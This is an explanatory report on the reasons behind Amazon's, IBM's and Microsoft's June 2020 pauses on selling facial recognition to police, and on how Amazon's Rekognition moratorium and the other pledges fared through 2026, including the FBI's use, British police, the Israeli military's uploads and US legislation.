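Jake Laperruque of POGO believed that the outcry after Floyd's death was the only reason for Amazon's reversal, according to *Amazon bans police use of its facial-recognition technology for a year* (2020), a Washington Post report reprinted by The Nation Thailand. The timing supports his view, since Amazon had refused the same demand for two years and then gave in about two weeks after the killing. Facial recognition had also become a more immediate concern, because activists feared that police would use it to identify and wrongly arrest demonstrators.

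The protests explain IBM's decision less well. An IBM representative told Axios that the company had made its decisions over a period of months and had already told customers. If so, IBM must have begun to leave the business before Floyd's death. This account made IBM look less responsive to the protests, which is some reason to believe it, although it may also have reassured clients. The protests probably explain why Krishna announced the exit in a letter about racial justice.

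Amazon explained its decision by citing Congress, which "in recent days" had seemed ready to regulate facial recognition. The Justice in Policing Act, introduced on June 8, contained such rules, but they were narrow. The text published by House Judiciary Committee Democrats (2020) barred real-time facial recognition on federal officers' body cameras. To run recorded footage through it later, officers would need a warrant naming the precise recording and a court's finding of probable cause that the search was relevant to a criminal investigation. State and local forces that took certain federal grants would have to write policies limiting facial recognition on body cameras to serious crimes or imminent threats, and requiring a court's permission and a second check of each match, according to Nextgov's *Policing Reform Bill Would Prohibit Embedding Facial Recognition in Body Cameras* (2020).

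None of this dealt with searches like those in Washington County, which used stills from store cameras. The bill was not close to becoming law either. It had 35 supporters in the Senate and 166 in the House, but no Republican cosponsors, and Republicans controlled the Senate. Amazon had also been asking for federal rules since 2019 without suspending sales. The bill gave Amazon a respectable reason to stop and may have made it worry about what lawmakers might add, but the bill alone is unlikely to have changed the company's mind.

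House Democrats tightened the bill's facial recognition rules after the companies' announcements. By June 24 they had replaced the warrant requirement with a complete ban on facial recognition for federal officers' camera footage, and had added a provision barring states from spending federal body camera grants on the technology, according to House Judiciary Committee Democrats' *Summary of H.R. 7120 (As Amended by Rules Manager’s Amendment)* (2020). The House passed the bill the next day. Bill Sponsor's *George Floyd Justice in Policing Act of 2020* (2020) lists no action on it after July 20.

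### Pressure from other companies

Mutale Nkonde, an AI policy adviser and a fellow at Harvard's Berkman Klein Center, thought IBM's letter had changed Amazon's position. She told MIT Technology Review that IBM was not a big player, but that sending the letter while Congress was considering police reform "really put Amazon in political danger." The quotation appears in the Berkman Klein Center's *The two-year fight to stop Amazon from selling face recognition*. Her account explains why Amazon acted on June 10, two weeks into the protests, because after IBM's exit any lawmaker could ask Amazon why it would not do the same. But she was interpreting events from outside, and no internal Amazon document has surfaced to confirm her account. Both companies faced the same protests and the same bill, so Amazon might have acted that week without IBM's letter.

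The evidence of imitation is stronger for Microsoft. After IBM's announcement, Consumer Reports asked Microsoft about its plans, and the company gave no details of any changes. After Amazon's pause, Joy Buolamwini, who co-wrote the *Gender Shades* audit, publicly called on Microsoft to take a stand, as did the Electronic Frontier Foundation, a digital rights group. Smith announced his pledge the next day and acknowledged that it was similar to Amazon's.

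### The campaigns, the research and the employees' letter

Campaigners had asked for the same thing in May 2018 and Amazon had refused ever since, so two years of campaigning cannot explain the date. Campaigners still claimed a share of the credit. Access Now wrote in *Amazon halts police use of Rekognition* that the move came "after years of pressure by civil society groups, investors, and other advocates." Kade Crockford of the ACLU of Massachusetts told Salon (2020) that the group had not expected Amazon to agree in 2018. In a later article, Crockford wrote that the companies had rebuffed the ACLU until the protests became too loud to ignore, but that the movement against face surveillance had been building for years by then.

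The earlier campaign may help explain why anger over Floyd's killing reached a cloud computing service, even though facial recognition played no part in his death. The ACLU and its allies had already made Rekognition notorious and had a specific demand ready. On June 9 civil rights groups demanded that Amazon cut all ties with law enforcement, and the next day the ACLU called on it to stop selling Ring cameras. Amazon paused only Rekognition, perhaps because the long campaign had singled out that product, or because it was much easier to give up than Ring's hundreds of police partnerships. The public evidence fits both explanations.

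The bias research had a similarly indirect effect. Access Now called the work of Buolamwini and Deborah Raji instrumental in revealing the problem, and news reports that week repeatedly cited it. But the audits were more than a year old. Amazon had spent that year disputing them, and in June it did not concede that its critics had been right about accuracy. IBM's request for audited bias tests comes closest to an acknowledgment, though Krishna did not mention IBM's own error rates. Microsoft had cited bias when it refused the California agency in 2019, so the research may have influenced its earlier decision not to sell to police more than its 2020 announcement.

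Microsoft also faced a protest from its own staff that week. On June 8 employees emailed Satya Nadella, the chief executive, and Kurt DelBene, an executive vice president, under the subject line "Our neighborhood has been turned into a warzone." According to Fox Business' *Microsoft workers push CEO to cancel police contracts, support defunding Seattle PD* (2020), about 20 employees in Seattle started the letter and roughly 250 signed it. They described helicopter noise and tear gas around their homes. They asked Microsoft to cancel its contracts with the Seattle police and other law enforcement agencies, to support defunding the Seattle department, and to call for the mayor's resignation.

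Smith's pledge came three days later but did not grant these demands. It covered facial recognition, which no American police department was buying from Microsoft. CBS News did not list facial recognition among the employees' demands, and the contracts they wanted to end were for other products. Microsoft had built the New York police a network of cameras and license plate readers, and sheriffs in California used its software to check license plates and criminal records. Asked about the letter, a spokesperson pointed to a blog post in which Nadella had written "We have to act." The letter may have made executives more eager to announce something about the police.

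### The money, and the charge of publicity

The sums involved seem to have been small for all three companies. Amazon had never disclosed how many agencies used Rekognition, so nobody outside the company could add up its police revenue, but Washington County's bills were tiny. Low revenue cannot explain the timing, since police sales were probably just as trivial to Amazon in 2018 and 2019, when it defended them. In June 2020, the protests made it much harder for Amazon to refuse demands to stop selling to police, and IBM's exit from the market made it harder still. Because the product earned so little, that pressure was probably enough to make Amazon suspend those sales.

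Critics took the low cost as a sign of bad faith. Evan Greer of the advocacy group Fight for the Future called Amazon's pause "nothing more than a public relations stunt," according to Vanian. Greer predicted that Amazon would spend the year making the software more accurate, and so better at surveillance, and then lobby for "industry-friendly" rules. Nicole Ozer of the ACLU of Northern California welcomed the pause but said the threat to civil liberties would not disappear in a year.

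The charge about lenient rules had some basis, especially for Microsoft, which had just helped pass a state law that many privacy experts thought too weak. Smith and Nadella argued that without a national law, responsible companies would leave the market to less scrupulous ones. Microsoft wanted a law under which it could sell to police, not a ban on police use. Amazon was just as open about wanting regulation without a ban. Jeff Bezos had told reporters in September 2019 that facial recognition had "really positive uses, so you don't want to put the brakes on it."

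Still, publicity does not fully explain what Amazon did. Reuters' *Amazon Suspends Police Use of Its Facial Recognition Software for One Year* described the pause as a reversal of the company's long-time defense of police use, and the pause surprised Laperruque, who had followed that defense closely. Evan Selinger, a philosopher at the Rochester Institute of Technology who studies facial recognition, had made a similar point about IBM the day before Amazon acted. He told Consumer Reports that whatever IBM was really sacrificing, its exit increased the pressure on other companies "to do better right away."

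## How the commitments held, June 2020 to November 2026

Amazon's moratorium was due to expire in June 2021. In May 2021, the company extended it indefinitely and gave no reason, according to Computer Weekly's *Amazon defends facial-recognition tech sale to FBI despite moratorium*. The moratorium was still in force in May 2026, but it covered much less than the June 10, 2020 announcement had suggested.

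### Amazon's narrower terms

The present version of the moratorium is in the service terms that AWS customers accept.

| | Announcement, June 2020 | Service terms, May 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Who must stop | Police | Police departments |
| Which technology | Amazon's facial recognition technology | Rekognition's face comparison feature |
| Which uses | All | Criminal investigations |
| Exception | Organizations that help trafficking victims and missing children | Any search for a missing person |
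| Duration | One year | No end date |

*Wording of the moratorium in the announcement by Amazon and in the terms published by AWS.*

Amazon narrowed the promise within about two weeks. Computer Weekly checked archived copies of Amazon's service terms on the Wayback Machine. The copy from June 24, 2020 did not mention the moratorium, and copies from June 26 onward limited it to criminal investigations. Amazon used the same wording in its 2022 proxy statement to shareholders. The limits therefore date from the moratorium's first weeks and were not invented years later to excuse a particular contract. But most people who had read the announcement had no reason to check the service terms afterward.

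The same section of the terms contains rules for law enforcement agencies that use face comparison in criminal investigations, which is puzzling because the moratorium suspends that use. A trained person must examine the evidence independently before acting on an identification that could affect someone's civil liberties. The agency must publish a description of how it uses facial recognition. It may not keep a particular person under sustained surveillance without a court order or similar review, except in an emergency.

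AWS defines a law enforcement agency as a government body whose main job is "criminal investigation, apprehension and prosecution." A city police department fits that definition, and AWS does not define "police department" separately. Perhaps the company is keeping its rules for law enforcement agencies for when it lifts the moratorium. Or it may think that some law enforcement agencies, such as the FBI, are not police departments, in which case the moratorium never applied to them.

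The rules set no minimum confidence threshold, though Amazon responded to the ACLU's 2018 test by insisting on 99 percent. They also leave disclosure to the police, whereas the employees who protested in 2018 wanted Amazon itself to name its police customers.

### The FBI and the British police

Amazon had declined in 2020 to say whether its moratorium covered federal agencies. In January 2024, the news site FedScoop found Rekognition on a Justice Department list of uses of artificial intelligence. The FBI was starting Project Tyr, in which it would adapt the service to find images containing nudity, weapons, explosives and "other identifying information."

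Nothing in that description requires face comparison. Rekognition has separate functions for labeling objects and for analyzing faces, and a customer needs permission for each, so the FBI could search seized photos for guns without comparing faces. Computer Weekly asked the FBI which functions it could use, but the FBI declined to comment. Computer Weekly also asked Amazon whether the moratorium covered federal agencies, whether Amazon had restricted the FBI's access to the face functions, and whether local police could reach them through the FBI.

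Amazon's spokesperson answered none of these questions directly. The company said it was "false" to suggest it had relaxed the moratorium, and that nothing in the disclosure indicated a violation by the FBI. That may well be true, but Amazon did not say whether this was because the FBI was not comparing faces or because it was not a police department. If it was the second reason, the moratorium would not limit the FBI's use of face comparison.

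Charles Forrest, a former senior account manager at AWS, accused Amazon of breaking its promise by selling Rekognition to British police. He sued the company in a British employment tribunal, claiming that it had dismissed him for reporting sales of facial recognition to Russia. According to Biometric Update's *AWS says it's keeping its word on cops' use of Rekognition*, documents from his case describe Rekognition being used to search millions of mugshots in the Police National Database, in police body cameras and in a young offenders' institution. Biometric Update had not verified the documents, and noted that they sometimes seemed to treat any use of AWS as a use of Rekognition.

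Amazon first stressed that a voluntary moratorium was not a legal obligation, then denied having breached it. It also denied the Russian sales and said it had fired Forrest in 2023 for gross misconduct, according to Biometric Update's *Amazon firm*. The same article cites a Financial Times report that British police kept and used Rekognition after the announcement, and notes that Amazon had never publicly promised to close existing police accounts. The Financial Times report is better evidence than Forrest's documents, but it does not settle whether Amazon breached the moratorium, which depends on whether the police were comparing faces in criminal investigations.

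The litigation has mostly been about procedure. The tribunal struck out Forrest's claims because he had not supplied a list of issues by its deadline (Backhouse Jones, 2025, *Strike-out overturned in Forrest v Amazon*). On June 10, 2025, the Employment Appeal Tribunal reversed that decision. *EAT sets key precedents on striking out for non-compliance*, published by his barrister's chambers, Cloisters, reports that Forrest had represented himself at first and that the appeal tribunal held that the lower tribunal should have considered whether a fair trial was still possible. Later that month, a former Amazon employee, evidently Forrest, failed to have the company's defense struck out (Janes, 2025, *Staffer Can't Ax Amazon's Defense To Russia Tech Sale Claim*).

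Neither ruling decided whether Forrest's allegations were true. A final ruling might not either, because he can win by showing that Amazon punished him unlawfully for raising concerns, without proving what British police did with Rekognition.

### The Israeli military's photographs

On November 16, 2026, the Guardian reported that the Israeli military had uploaded 3.5 million photographs of Palestinians to Amazon's cloud to use Rekognition. According to The Jerusalem Post's *IDF uploaded 3.5 million Palestinian photos to Amazon servers, report claims*, the reporters, Harry Davies and Yuval Abraham, relied on leaked documents and interviews with military sources. A department called Rolling Stone, which keeps a large database of photographs of Palestinians in Gaza and the West Bank, reportedly notified Amazon of the upload in early 2024. The photographs went to a data center near Tel Aviv.

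The military also reportedly used Rekognition early in the war to look for hostages abducted on October 7, 2023 and for suspected terrorists. BriefTea's *Israel Uploaded 3.5m Photos Of Palestinians To Amazon Face-Scanning Tool*, a digest of a Haaretz report, says it is unclear whether the system built on the 3.5 million photographs ever became operational, or where all the photographs came from. Bureau of AI's *Israeli military reportedly uploaded 3.5 million Palestinian photos to Amazon Rekognition* says the documents do not establish what accuracy thresholds or human review the military applied, or that a Rekognition match led to any particular arrest. The New York Times had earlier reported that commercial facial recognition in Gaza misidentified some civilians as terrorists, but the Jerusalem Post's summary does not connect those errors to Amazon.

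The Israeli military refused to discuss its operational contracts when the Jerusalem Post asked about the report. AWS told the Guardian that it lacked "visibility" into what customers run in its cloud, and denied that soldiers had worked from Amazon's Tel Aviv offices.

None of this breaches the moratorium, because an army is not a police department, and the 2020 announcement would not have covered it either. But AWS's answer raises doubt about whether Amazon can enforce the moratorium. Amazon can check whether an account belongs to a police department, but if it can't see what the account is doing, it can hardly tell a search for a missing child from a search for a shoplifter, a distinction its promise has depended on since June 2020.

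A case at Microsoft a year earlier suggests that a cloud company can learn more about how customers use its services than Amazon implied. In August 2025 the Guardian reported that an Israeli intelligence unit was storing intercepted Palestinian phone calls on Microsoft's cloud. The following month Brad Smith, Microsoft's president, announced that the company had found evidence supporting parts of the report and had cut off some of the unit's services. Smith said Microsoft had examined its own business records without opening the customer's files. The case did not involve facial recognition, but Amazon presumably also has business records it could examine.

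### A new petition at Amazon

The Guardian's report set off another employee campaign. A group called Amazon Worker Intifada started an internal petition demanding that Amazon stop selling facial recognition to Israel, investigate how customers including Israel and ICE use Rekognition, and not punish workers for discussing the matter on company platforms. On November 20, Saunders (2026) reported in *Amazon Worker Intifada calls on company to investigate and cease facial recognition* that the internal petition had 248 signatures and a public version had 548. Saunders wrote for an activist news site and presented the use of Rekognition at Gaza checkpoints as established fact.

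The new petition was at most four days old but already had 248 signatures, a little over half the number that the anonymous op-ed of October 2018 claimed for the letter against police sales. Ahmed Shahrour, an organizer and software engineer whom Amazon had fired, told Saunders that workers had delivered the same demands with 500 signatures in May 2021, 300 that October and 1,700 in 2023, and that Amazon "did nothing" each time. Those petitions predate the reported upload, so they must have been about Amazon's business with Israel more generally.

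Shahrour pointed to the 2020 moratorium as evidence that Amazon gives in to pressure. In its own statement, the group calls the moratorium a "bone" that Amazon threw to keep workers quiet while it sold Rekognition to bigger customers. Both can be true, since Amazon did change its policy in 2020 but chose a concession that did not affect most of its government business. The precedent is not very encouraging for a petition on its own, though, because Amazon gave in only after nationwide protests.

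### Microsoft and IBM

Microsoft promised not to sell facial recognition to American police until the country had a suitable national law. Congress has not passed one. Microsoft later wrote the restriction into its product terms, which bar US police departments, and customers acting for them, from using the facial recognition services of Azure, its cloud. This is stricter than Amazon's version in that it has no exception for particular kinds of police work. But it may not cover federal agencies such as the FBI and the DEA, which are not obviously police departments. The ACLU complained of the same weakness in June 2020.

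In June 2022 Microsoft began requiring customers to apply for access to its face recognition features. It also announced that it would retire the features that guess a person's emotions, age or gender. *Gender Shades*, the first audit, had tested gender classification, which Microsoft greatly improved afterward and then withdrew.

Biometric Update reported that in 2024 Microsoft extended its ban on facial recognition by American police to Azure OpenAI, the service through which it sells OpenAI's models. The extension mattered because newer models accept photographs as well as text, so police might have used one to identify a face without buying a dedicated facial recognition product.

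IBM's conduct is harder to reconcile with what people thought it had promised. In August 2023 The Verge and Liberty Investigates, a British investigative newsroom, reported that IBM had signed a £54.7 million contract with the Home Office, the British interior ministry, to develop a biometrics platform. The platform would let police and immigration officers compare fingerprints and photographs of faces with government databases.

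IBM replied that it still did not offer general-purpose facial recognition, and that the platform could not process video and was not a tool of mass surveillance. Arvind Krishna never explained what he meant by "general purpose" in his 2020 letter to Congress, and a system built for one ministry arguably falls outside the term, so the contract is consistent with a narrow reading of the letter. But a large police contract with the Home Office plainly contradicts the complete exit that an unnamed source had described to Reuters at the time of the letter.

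### Congress

Amazon said in 2020 that a year might give Congress enough time to pass rules. Two weeks later, a group of Democrats announced the Facial Recognition and Biometric Technology Moratorium Act, which was much stricter than anything the companies had asked for. The sponsors cited the companies' pledges in *Reps. Pressley, Jayapal, Tlaib, Clarke & Sens. Markey, Merkley Announce Legislation* (Office of Rep. Ayanna Pressley, 2020). They introduced the bill again in June 2021 and in March 2023, the latter according to *Jayapal, Markey Lead Colleagues on Legislation to Ban Government Use of Facial* (Office of Rep. Pramila Jayapal, 2023). The latest version dates from September 25, 2026, when Senator Edward Markey's office issued a release carried by Targeted News Service.

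The bill would bar federal agencies from identifying people by face, voice or gait until Congress passed a law permitting it. It would also make certain grants to state and local governments, including police grants, depend on their adopting similar moratoriums. Courts could not admit information agencies collected in violation of the law, and people could sue over the unlawful use of their data, according to IANS's *US Congresswoman reintroduces bill to curb federal use of facial recognition* (2026). The sponsors are all Democrats, and three earlier attempts failed.

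The sponsors' main concern has shifted somewhat from local police to immigration enforcement. They said in September that they were responding partly to a mobile facial recognition app used by ICE and Customs and Border Protection (CBP). Some of them had introduced a separate bill in February 2026, the ICE Out of Our Faces Act, which would ban both agencies from using facial recognition and make them delete the data they had collected (Office of Rep. Pramila Jayapal, *Markey, Jayapal, Merkley, Wyden Introduce Bill to Ban ICE and CBP Use*, 2026). Amazon's moratorium covers police departments and would not obviously stop either agency from using Rekognition.

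As of late 2026, the United States has no comprehensive federal law on facial recognition. Some states and cities have their own rules, which differ widely.

### Police use and wrongful arrests

Police had never depended on the three companies for facial recognition. The best-known alternative is Clearview AI, a New York company that collects photographs from social media and other websites, so officers can search for people who have never been arrested. Hoan Ton-That, then its chief executive, told the BBC in March 2023 that the company had run nearly a million searches for American police. Miami's police confirmed to the BBC that they used Clearview for every type of crime, about 450 times a year.

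The million searches are Clearview's own figure. If they built up over four or five years, they averaged at least 200,000 a year, 200 times the roughly 1,000 that the Washington County sheriff's office ran in 2018. In 2021 the Government Accountability Office, which audits the government for Congress, reported that 20 of the 42 federal agencies with law enforcement officers that it surveyed owned or used facial recognition systems.

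The first widely reported wrongful arrest from a face search became public on June 24, 2020, two weeks after Amazon's announcement. Detroit police had arrested Robert Williams that January on suspicion of stealing watches from a shop, after a search matched his driver's license photo with a still from a security camera. The software came from DataWorks Plus, a specialist contractor, so a moratorium at Amazon, Microsoft or IBM would not have prevented the arrest. Detroit settled with Williams in 2024 and agreed to stop arresting people based on a face search alone.

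By January 2025 the Washington Post had counted at least eight wrongful arrests after false facial recognition matches. It also found that 15 police departments had arrested people identified by the software without other evidence connecting them to the crime. The ACLU filed two more wrongful arrest suits in 2026, in Maryland in April and in Florida in June, according to *Facial Recognition Moratorium Act Reintroduced* (Mills, 2026).

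Nobody can calculate an error rate from these cases, because the total number of searches by American police is unknown. The count of cases is also almost certainly too low, since some defendants never learn that police ran a search.

For similar reasons, nobody can measure how much the June 2020 decisions reduced police use. Of the three companies, only Amazon had known American police customers. Two were known in 2018, and one of them, Orlando, had ended its pilot in July 2019 after repeated technical problems. The direct effect on searches was probably small, and agencies that lost Rekognition could buy from another vendor. Nobody can estimate how many more agencies would have signed up with Amazon if it had kept selling.

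The decisions may also have encouraged lawmakers to restrict police directly. Boston's city council voted to ban city use of facial recognition on June 24, 2020, and Portland, Oregon, followed in September. But the councils were responding to the same protests as the companies, and San Francisco had passed its ban a year before any company acted. Some later restrictions did not last. New Orleans banned the technology in December 2020 but allowed its police to use it again in 2022.
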